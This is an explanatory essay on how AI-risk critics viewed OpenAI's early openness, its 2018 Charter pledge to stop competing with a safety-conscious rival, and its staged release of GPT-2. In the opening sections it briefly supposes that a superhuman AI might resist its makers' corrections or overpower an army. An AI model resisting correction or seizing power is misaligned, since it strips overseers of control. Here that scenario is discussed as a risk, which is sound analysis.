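# How AI-risk critics read OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

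## What the critics objected to before 2018

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever as research director. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) reported $1 billion in commitments from its funders and said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman added that the many would restrain the occasional bad actor.

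The formal wording left more room for exceptions. The certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, commits the corporation to seek to open-source technology only "when applicable". The launch statement also exists in two versions. Ariel Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

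### Two groups of critics

The AI-risk critics were writers and researchers who thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, and who criticized OpenAI's founding strategy for that reason. They drew on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and about the even more capable systems that might follow.

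Many machine-learning researchers had the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was too closed, especially after it held back a model in 2019. Toby Shevlane writes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that openly sharing software is routine and expected in their field. Fortune (2025) recalls that many academics at the time called OpenAI's warnings overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. A step towards secrecy that satisfies the AI-risk critics is therefore likely to give these researchers a new complaint.

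People who worried about AI disagreed about openness. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that the disagreement existed both within and outside the AI safety community, and that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. Bill Hibbard (2016) defended open source AI in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, hoping to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale projects.

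"Openness" can mean publishing a lab's methods, code, data or weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it). A lab can share some of these and withhold the rest.

### Open results help careless developers

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published the best-known early objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. The journalist Steven Levy had asked Altman and Musk what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used their AI. Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because anyone who could control a superintelligence would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. He worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests a design until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and gives no thought to control.

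The argument needs three premises. First, building an AI without safety tests is faster than building one with them. Second, at least one person able to use published results will skip the tests. Third, publication gives that person whatever the careful team has learned, which removes the head start that might have offset the team's slower pace. It follows that "the most careless person in the world" sets the speed of AI research. Altman's reply about good users containing bad ones does not answer this argument, because the danger is an AI that no user controls.

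How bad the outcome would be depends on two further assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to superhuman ability too quick for anyone to react to. Alexander supported it by analogy with evolution, where some twenty million years separate cows from hominids with spears but only tens of thousands separate those hominids from people with nuclear weapons. The second is that control is difficult. Google can patch its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and its makers might learn little about a strong version from testing a weak one. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control easy, who owns AI matters most and OpenAI's plan makes sense.

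He also asked what openness was supposed to prevent. He argued that governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too powerful, unless its AI becomes able to defeat an army before anyone notices. That exception is again a fast takeoff, the case in which sharing the research is most dangerous. This argument is weaker than the rest of the essay because it relies on governments acting in time, and because the comparison with Microsoft's failure to take over the internet gives little reason for confidence about AGI.

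A small model in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* shows how much publication can help a minor player. In the model, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, the probability per idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If *r* = 0.1, a team of ten working for one year is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed when five ideas are missing, but only about 6.6 times as likely when four of the five are already public. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic and used it to study a different question, who would end up holding power, but it also bears on Alexander's worry.

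The objection leaves out hardware. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. A careless person with a laptop is then no threat, and the objection depends on how many careless organisations can afford the machines.

### Openness uses up the leader's spare time

Bostrom's paper, which was circulating by August 2016 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017, is more cautious than Alexander's essay. Bostrom judged that publishing code and ideas is mostly good in the short term, because existing techniques spread at little cost and more people can apply them. The medium-term effects are less clear. A general rule of openness might reduce the profits that pay for research, but a single lab choosing to be more open would probably still speed up progress and do some net good.

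The long term looks different because two other problems dominate it: the control problem, how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and what Bostrom calls the political problem, how to get whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness would have a fairly minor effect on the overall speed of research in the long term. He was more concerned that shared algorithms would bring the leading developers closer together in the last stage before superintelligence. That would intensify what writers on AI risk call race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work so as not to fall behind.

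His example is a safety mechanism that a team can finish only once the rest of the system works, and that takes a further six months. A developer with a year's lead can wait for it, but one with a month's lead can do so only if it is willing to let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises when safety reduces performance, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A larger group of close competitors is more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

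This objection holds even without a Dr. Amoral, because a careful leader may cut corners if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the lab behind it is less careful. But the objection assumes that the leader would use any lead it had to work on safety, and Bostrom offers no evidence that real labs would.

He gave considerable weight to the case for openness. He argued that it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and that outsiders may catch risks that insiders have talked themselves out of seeing. He thought sharing safety techniques was almost entirely good, but saw openness about capabilities as mixed, since it helps society prepare but may also spur rivals on.

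A lab could in principle get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks by starting open and closing when the stakes rise. But Bostrom pointed out that a policy the lab can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI", and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons to favour openness. He listed cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration among the measures that might ease the race.

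### A new lab intensifies the race even if it publishes nothing

In the 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman objected mainly to OpenAI's existence and secondarily to its open publication. He argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, its "very existence" made an arms race with DeepMind, the London laboratory, more likely. In his view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work near a dangerous threshold, and a credible competitor removed that lead. Each team might then trust itself more than the other, see the other hurrying, and hurry in turn. He thought open publication made matters worse by creating further competitors, some of which might have no interest in safety.

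Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, he conceded, publishing useful research was a public good, but he thought OpenAI did harm by drawing money, talent and public attention away from groups working on the long-run problem. As evidence, he cited a grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four such groups combined.

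Commenters disputed the two-lab picture. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups that predated OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was developing but thought OpenAI had contributed far less to it than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol and alarmed governments in Asia. A third argued that people would take safety more seriously from a lab that also did leading research. These replies make Hoffman's effect look much smaller, because one more lab takes little from the leader's margin if five or six are already close together. But they do not show that OpenAI slowed anyone down, and by Bostrom's reasoning each extra competitor still makes restraint harder to coordinate.

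### What OpenAI had already accepted by 2017

The first objection reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and called the open-source approach "actually very dangerous", according to a document from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever summarised the essay fairly and accepted much of its conclusion. He wrote that as the lab got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI.

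OpenAI's public language also changed. Before the Charter, OpenAI wrote on a mission page that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but in the long term expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Alexander had ended his essay hoping for almost exactly this, a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

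At least one critic's objection had been resolved by 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017), explaining its grant of $30 million over three years, wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly. It had since seen content from OpenAI that allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secure, and was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI, whose staff reviewed the explanation before publication. It disclosed that its director, who was joining OpenAI's board, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

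When a commenter pointed out that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had both said they would not release dangerous work, Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity", a set of promises that contradicted one another. Both readings fit the record, because by the spring of 2017 OpenAI had accepted in principle that it would one day withhold things for safety, but the documents gave no threshold and named nobody to apply one. Later moves towards secrecy should therefore be compared with this position as well as with Altman's 2015 promise.

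### What would count as a concession

The strongest sign of a concession is a change of conduct, in which OpenAI acts against its own interests in a way it otherwise wouldn't have, or gives up something it would otherwise have done. A change of stated policy is a weaker sign, because a new public rule or commitment may or may not affect later conduct. A change of tone is weaker still, as when executives talk more about danger while the rules and the work stay the same. Sutskever's email was none of these when he wrote it, because outsiders could not see it and it did not change what the lab was doing.

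OpenAI's tax filings show a clear change in policy. Simon Willison (2026) compared them year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Fortune (2026) reviewed the same filings and found identical wording for 2016 and 2017. OpenAI gave no reason for the deletion, so the change cannot show that it had accepted anyone's argument.

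For each objection a concession would look roughly like this:

| Objection | In conduct | In stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open results help careless developers | Holding back methods, code or weights because of what others might do with them | A rule that safety can override publication, with someone named to decide |
| Openness uses up the leader's spare time | Protecting a lead, then slowing down to spend it on safety work | A commitment to give up speed for safety under stated conditions |
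| A new lab intensifies the race | Staying behind the frontier, or giving up the race to help a rival | A promise to do so, with a trigger that outsiders can check |

In the first row, the lab's motive matters. A lab that keeps its weights secret so it can sell access to them also keeps them from careless developers. This gives the critics part of what they wanted, but the lab has not accepted their reasoning and may publish again when the market changes. Secrecy alone does not address Hoffman's objection. It may not even help with the race in general, because Bostrom cites a simple model in which labs take more risks when they learn what their rivals can do, even if they learn nothing about how to build the system. A lab that announces a striking result but withholds the code could meet Alexander's objection while making Bostrom's problem worse.

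The moves that first put these tests to use came within two years:

- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a model that generates text, and withholds the full version.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 model.

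## The Charter's promise to stop competing, as read in 2018

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, according to the *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018), an online chronology of the lab. The one-page text gives OpenAI's mission and a definition of AGI, then sets out principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. OpenAI wrote that the Charter reflected two years of work on its strategy, including feedback from people inside and outside the lab. It didn't name those people, so the text isn't evidence that any AI-risk critic influenced the wording.

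OpenAI had other reasons to restate its strategy that spring. In a 2024 reply to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI wrote that its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. Talks with Musk about setting up a for-profit company broke down, and he left in February 2018, saying the lab had no chance of success. The *Timeline of OpenAI* records that the lab announced new donors the same month, including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds work on AI risk. So OpenAI had donors and recruits to persuade as well as critics, and it wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources".

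### The pledge, phrase by phrase

The promise that attracted the most attention is under "long-term safety". OpenAI wrote that it worried about a race in the last stages of AGI development that would leave developers too little time for safety work. It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is the stop-and-assist pledge, which some writers call the merge-and-assist clause.

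The pledge addresses Bostrom's worry that a leader with a rival close behind has no time for safety work. If the rival stops competing, the leader regains some of that time. OpenAI did not specify what its assistance would consist of, but if it included lending researchers and computers, the leader might also widen its lead over other competitors.

Whether the pledge would ever take effect depends on several phrases, beginning with "value-aligned". OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter but not this term, which most naturally means sharing OpenAI's aim of safe AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A strict reader could use that promise to rule out almost any large company or government, while a lenient one could accept any developer that claims to have good intentions.

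"Safety-conscious" is no more precise. DeepMind, which Google owned, was the obvious test case in 2018. Hoffman had acknowledged a year earlier that DeepMind put some resources into safety research, which might be enough to qualify. But Musk had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and according to OpenAI he left saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor. People who join a lab to counter Google may be slow to trust Google with AGI. Hoffman had warned that each team might trust itself more than the other, and the pledge lets OpenAI decide whether the other team is safety-conscious.

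As an example of "comes close", OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" that the rival had better than even odds of succeeding within two years. This is the most concrete part of the pledge, and two years is useful warning if a safety mechanism takes six months to finish, as in Bostrom's illustration. But "typical" and "might" make it an example rather than a rule, and OpenAI did not say whose estimate would count.

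The example also works badly in a crowded race. Suppose five labs each have an independent 20 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, yet each lab is well below the better-than-even chance that the trigger requires. If "success" means building AGI first, only one project at a time can have better-than-even odds, and when several are close together probably none will. The example trigger is therefore least likely to be met when there are many close competitors, the situation that worried Bostrom most.

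Somebody would also have to make the estimate, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, thought the tools for this were poor. Nine days after the Charter came out, he submitted *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He wrote that the field lacked basic inputs for measuring AI and how it was likely to evolve. One of his examples was that self-driving car companies kept their performance figures secret. A lab approaching AGI would have stronger reasons to do the same. If leading labs all published less, as OpenAI expected to do, each would know less about how close the others were.

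The words "before we do" limit the pledge to cases in which OpenAI is behind. If OpenAI were the leader, the pledge would not require it to slow down or use its lead to work on safety. The closest the Charter comes is a general commitment to do the research required to make AGI safe, which does not mention speed. The pledge also does not apply if the leading project is careless. OpenAI would then be free to race that project, which is the kind of race Alexander feared.

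The wording is ambiguous when two labs are nearly level. If a rival has a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 50 per cent chance, the rival meets the example trigger, but it is far from clear that it will succeed "before" OpenAI. A small change in OpenAI's estimate of its own prospects could decide whether the promise applies, and OpenAI would have a strong interest in the answer.

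Finally, OpenAI wrote that it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". A good reason to leave them open was that nobody in 2018 could know whether the leading project would belong to a company, a university or a state, or what help it would need. Detailed terms might have been wrong by the time they mattered. But a company close to AGI might not want another lab's researchers inside its project, and OpenAI did not make clear whether it would still stop competing if the other side refused its help. The two sides would also be bargaining when each had the most to gain from holding out.

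### Who would decide

By default OpenAI would judge each of these points itself, because the Charter provides no outside arbiter or procedure. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which gives the lab a standard for its decisions but no particular person or body to whom it must justify them.

Two earlier arrangements were candidates for the job. Open Philanthropy had announced in 2017 that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. In January 2016, during a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI's researchers, Sutskever had said in answers that Futurism reproduced that OpenAI would build an ethics committee, starting with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman. By April 2018 Musk had left the board, and OpenAI mentioned neither arrangement in the Charter.

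The pledge did receive publicity. Clark included the full text of the principles in his testimony to Congress, said that it committed OpenAI to them, and urged that it become easier and more acceptable for private companies to bind themselves publicly like this. The wording in his testimony matches OpenAI's website, so there is no dispute about what the lab promised, unlike with its launch statement, which has two versions.

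A public promise can be useful even if nobody can enforce it in court. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), where he wrote that he liked the Charter because it put tremendous pressure on OpenAI from its staff and the public. That pressure works best when a breach is obvious. Employees would almost certainly notice if OpenAI abandoned safety research altogether, but they might disagree in good faith about whether a rival was value-aligned or whether its chance of success was 45 or 55 per cent.

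OpenAI could also withdraw the promise. It wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI, but included no rule on whether or how the text could change. Bostrom had similarly argued that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment if the lab can reverse it. From 2022 on, people argued over whether the trigger had been met. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

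### Staying at the cutting edge

Directly below the pledge, under "technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI had already argued, on the mission page that preceded the Charter, that being at the forefront of the field would let it influence the conditions under which people create AGI.

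In principle the two commitments are compatible, because OpenAI could compete until someone else came close to building AGI and then stop. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, so stopping would not count as failure. The pledge is also worth more from a lab at the frontier, because a strong competitor that withdraws relieves more of the pressure on the leader and has more expertise to share.

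A lab at the cutting edge is one of the close competitors that make it hard for the leader to pause, and the pledge does not change this until its trigger, when AGI is probably about two years away. Even then, a leader that doubts OpenAI will keep its word, or expects OpenAI to judge it unfit, has the same reason to hurry as before. Hoffman had objected to OpenAI's presence in the race at any stage. The pledge covers only the end of the race, and for the earlier part OpenAI reaffirmed the strategy he had criticised.

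OpenAI's argument for technical leadership could also become an argument against stopping. If only labs at the frontier can influence how AGI turns out, a lab that stops competing loses influence just when it matters most. Its managers could reasonably tell themselves that humanity would be better off if they kept competing. Assisting the leading lab might preserve some of that influence, but would depend on an agreement that nobody had yet negotiated.

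The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the day after the Charter, presented the document as a declaration that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI" and wanted to make machines smarter than people. In the Washington testimony that included the pledge, Clark recommended supporting universities so that the United States "continues to define the frontier of AI research". Wanting one's country to lead is consistent with promising to yield to a responsible rival, but it raises the question of whether OpenAI would ever have considered a foreign government's project value-aligned.

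### How people worried about AI risk responded

The warmest response came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote regular summaries of new work in the field. That April, Shah was "very excited" by the Charter and singled out the pledge. Shah saw it as a good sign that the important actors could be brought to cooperate on building aligned AI and avoid a competitive race. The comment is only a few lines long and does not discuss who would judge a rival or what would count as close, so it is better evidence that the promise was welcome than that it could be relied on.

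According to the *Timeline of OpenAI*, a user called wunan linked to the Charter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, on the day it appeared. One reader there found it "pretty encouraging". They remembered OpenAI's earlier goals as dubious or at least confusing, and thought the new principles seemed reasonable. But they had not followed the lab closely enough to know whether it was an organisation that sticks to its principles.

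In June 2018 another participant brought up the Charter in the forum's open thread, a monthly page for miscellaneous comments. The commenter wrote that it sounded like incredibly good and important news and seemed genuine and "distinct from trying to merely appease critics", but wondered whether this optimism was naive. The commenter had not seen anyone on the forum mention the Charter, though a link to it had been posted there in April. A keen reader's missing the link suggests that the Charter had not drawn much attention on the forum.

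The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's newsletter quoted the Charter's prediction that OpenAI would publish less and mentioned its emphasis on long-term safety and on avoiding late-stage races. The institute is a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI. The newsletter gave no opinion on the Charter and did not mention the promise to stop competing.

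There is no known response from 2018 by Yudkowsky, Alexander, Bostrom or Hoffman. They may have commented in private or in places that are now hard to find, and their apparent silence is not evidence of approval or disapproval. The favourable reactions came from people who shared the critics' concerns but had not made the main objections. These reactions show that some of them saw the Charter as real progress, but not that anyone withdrew an objection because of it.

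### Had OpenAI already said it would publish less?

The Charter's passage on publishing comes at the end, under "cooperative orientation". OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This matches Bostrom's distinction between safety techniques and capabilities.

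A reader of the LessWrong link post doubted that the lab had changed its mind. This reader thought the idea of giving everyone an AGI came from the launch interview with Musk and Altman, and that the people who worked at OpenAI had always treated openness as conditional. The co-chairs had been much less guarded than the staff. Altman had told Levy that "security through secrecy" had rarely worked for technology, although he admitted he was still not completely certain about sharing AI.

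The reader's first example was Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, who gave an interview a week or two after the launch. The interviewer asked what OpenAI would do if it found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy compared this to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, whose ethical problems had recently led scientists to hold a conference on how to proceed. In a similar situation at OpenAI, he said, "we'd have to talk about it." He said the lab shared its work by default but was not obliged to share everything, and in that sense its name was a misnomer.

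The second example was Brockman's answer in the Reddit session, which Futurism reproduced, to a question about what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. He said that the only fixed goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and that everything else was a tactic. He considered openness the best tactic for now, but said OpenAI would put safety first "given an irreconcilable conflict" and would be transparent about any change of approach unless that seemed unsafe too. He also allowed for rare exceptions unrelated to safety, such as writing proprietary code for an important partner.

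Sutskever was more cautious in the same session. If OpenAI made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, he said, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". This was weaker than his private email to Musk that month, in which he accepted much of Alexander's argument. In public he suggested that some results might need special handling but left out his reasoning. In the part of the email that Willison (2024) reproduced, Sutskever specified that an unscrupulous developer would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware", so his argument does not rely on the weaker claim that anyone with a laptop is a threat.

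These statements show that OpenAI's staff had reserved the right to withhold results from the beginning, so the Charter conceded less about publishing than it would seem to a reader who knew only Altman's launch promise. The Charter's language was stronger, however. In 2016 Sutskever and Brockman talked about what they would do *if* a conflict arose, whereas in 2018 OpenAI stated as official policy that it *expected* safety and security to reduce its publishing. It still did not give a date, a threshold or a description of the research this would affect.

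However, the reader's evidence does not apply to the pledge, because Karpathy, Brockman and Sutskever were talking about what OpenAI would share. None of them suggested that it might stop competing with another lab. Giving up a race could be a much greater sacrifice than holding back a paper. If the Charter contained a new concession to the critics, it was this pledge, although it did not require OpenAI to give up anything in 2018 because no project had come close to AGI.

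Clark's testimony suggests what OpenAI meant by "security" that spring. He described deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, and warned about automated propaganda. He also cited a report on the malicious use of AI that OpenAI staff had published with others in February. He argued that traditional controls did not seem to apply to software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary hardware, and that developers should "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". This is a reason to withhold far weaker systems than the ones Alexander had in mind, because people with bad intentions can misuse a working tool without a hard takeoff or loss of control.

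The Charter predicted more secrecy at OpenAI but dropped two safeguards from the earlier mission page. It left out the formal processes OpenAI had expected to create for withholding technology and the promise not to withhold information for private benefit.

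## The decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019

Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI acted on its prediction that it would publish less. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but OpenAI said it would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

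### What OpenAI published and what it kept

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes a passage of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep out junk, the lab used only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. In training, the model predicts the next word of a real text, and software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the dataset can be very large. To generate text, the software takes an opening from a user, picks one of the likelier next words, adds it and repeats.

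OpenAI called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of the first GPT, from 2018. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. In the best-known sample, OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it continued the story as a news report that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI admitted that a good sample usually took a few tries. The model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes made factual errors such as describing fires burning under water.

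Enthusiasts and sceptics disputed how large an advance GPT-2 was, and both could find test results to support them. Researchers often score language models by perplexity. If a model gives the *N* words of a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would score 20, and lower scores are better. On one collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, it improved the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score about 1 or 2. But GPT-2 got only 63 per cent of the LAMBADA words right, compared with 59 per cent for the previous best system.

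OpenAI divided the work as follows:

| Published in February 2019 | Withheld |
|---|---|
| A technical paper | The training dataset |
| The weights of the smallest model, with 117 million parameters | The weights of the models with 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Code for generating text | The training code |

The division between what OpenAI released and what it withheld was less strict than it looks. According to Shevlane, the published files included some of the code necessary for training. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, pointed out that OpenAI had also described how to build the dataset. Outsiders mainly lacked the finished weights and the computing power to produce them. OpenAI added a line to the small model's standard open-source licence asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its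 output, but Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce it.

In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example of the concerns behind it. The lab called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not say who had made the decision or what evidence would lead it to release the rest. It did not announce its plan for a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time, until May.

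### How the lab reached the decision

Shevlane's thesis contains the most detailed account of the decision. He interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, and used pseudonyms for most of those he quotes. The OpenAI staff among them were looking back on a controversy and had reason to defend themselves, although some of what they told him was unflattering.

The idea of "malicious use" was already familiar at the lab. The earliest use of the phrase that Shevlane found dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow argued that the most important safety problem was people using AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the February 2018 report that Clark cited to Congress, developed the idea. The report, written mostly by academics at Oxford and Cambridge along with some OpenAI staff, said that others could often reproduce new algorithms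 within days or weeks. It asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons, but left the question open. A co-author who worked at OpenAI told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish and when. The report's lead author, Miles Brundage, had joined OpenAI by the time of GPT-2 and co-wrote the announcement.

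A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some colleagues told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The model improved as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He shared the results with colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and thought they alarmed people further.

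The lab was also watching Google. On 29 January 2019, sixteen days before the announcement, Google researchers published a post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and mentioned generating realistic, long articles as an exciting possible use. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google would soon release such systems as usual. They thought that if Google did so first, withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing, and OpenAI would lose the chance to influence how people thought about machine-written text.

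Cameron also described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing", and a second member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that there was some symbolism. Cameron recalled the lab's thinking as "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" He said that progress was speeding up, and that if the field did not begin to change its publication norms while the effort still looked like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when the norms would matter a great deal.

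### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the model to get attention. François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt and irresponsible fearmongering, VentureBeat reported. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued that OpenAI knew newspapers like stories about dangerous AI and held the model back to prompt them. The coverage, on this theory, would make the lab better known and its safety work seem more valuable. As evidence, KDnuggets noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2. According to Shevlane, onlookers also suspected a financial motive because the lab was raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit.

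The press briefing angered people who had no objection to the decision itself. One researcher whom Shevlane quotes thought OpenAI was right not to release the larger model but had explained itself badly and to the wrong audience. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that journalists had received access before researchers and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" had followed. The Next Web observed that the story immediately became about the withheld model, and that AI researchers ended up arguing over exaggerated headlines instead of the ethics of release. Many researchers also feared that if AI failed to live up to the excitement such coverage created, funding would dry up as it had in earlier "AI winters".

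Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, answered the complaint that the model was nothing special. He agreed that it contained no real algorithmic leap. But he argued that the hardest step in the history of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and that OpenAI had shown what people could now do with these methods. Howard had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models and had warned about their misuse for some time, but the wider community took notice only when it saw GPT-2's output, and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

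This answers the claim that GPT-2 did not deserve attention, but it does not settle why OpenAI sought it. The briefing is weak evidence either way, because a lab would brief journalists whether it wanted fame or wanted to warn the public and start a debate about publication norms. Cameron's memory of colleagues worrying about the midterms is more useful, because it places the concern months before there was an announcement to publicise. He also said that staff had expected the reaction to be "awful". Both points count against a pure stunt, although they rest on one person's later recollection, and a lab can worry about misuse and still enjoy the publicity.

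Shevlane gives a reason the suspicion would have arisen whatever OpenAI's motives were. Withholding a model makes a difference only if it can do something that freely available models cannot, so a lab has to justify the decision by saying that its work is new as well as dangerous. Careers in the field depend on credit for new results, so other researchers will take that as a boast. University researchers already felt that company labs marketed their papers better and collected more than their share of citations. One critic noted that GPT-2 had improved the record on the Wikipedia test by only 0.8 and joked that this must be what made it dangerous. Another wrote that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research.

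The need to point to something new also affected which dangers OpenAI discussed. Governments could use language models to search and classify people's messages, for example, but BERT, which Google had already released, did that about as well. Keeping GPT-2 private would have made little difference to surveillance, so OpenAI concentrated on the dangers of machine-written text, which GPT-2 was clearly better at producing.

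If Shevlane is right, the boastful tone of OpenAI's warning is almost no evidence either way about whether it was sincere. Outsiders could have judged the warning better if OpenAI had published evidence for it, and EFF had a strong complaint about this. It pointed out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of possible harms and nothing like a rigorous risk assessment, while preventing independent researchers from making their own.

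### Whether a symbolic decision was an insincere one

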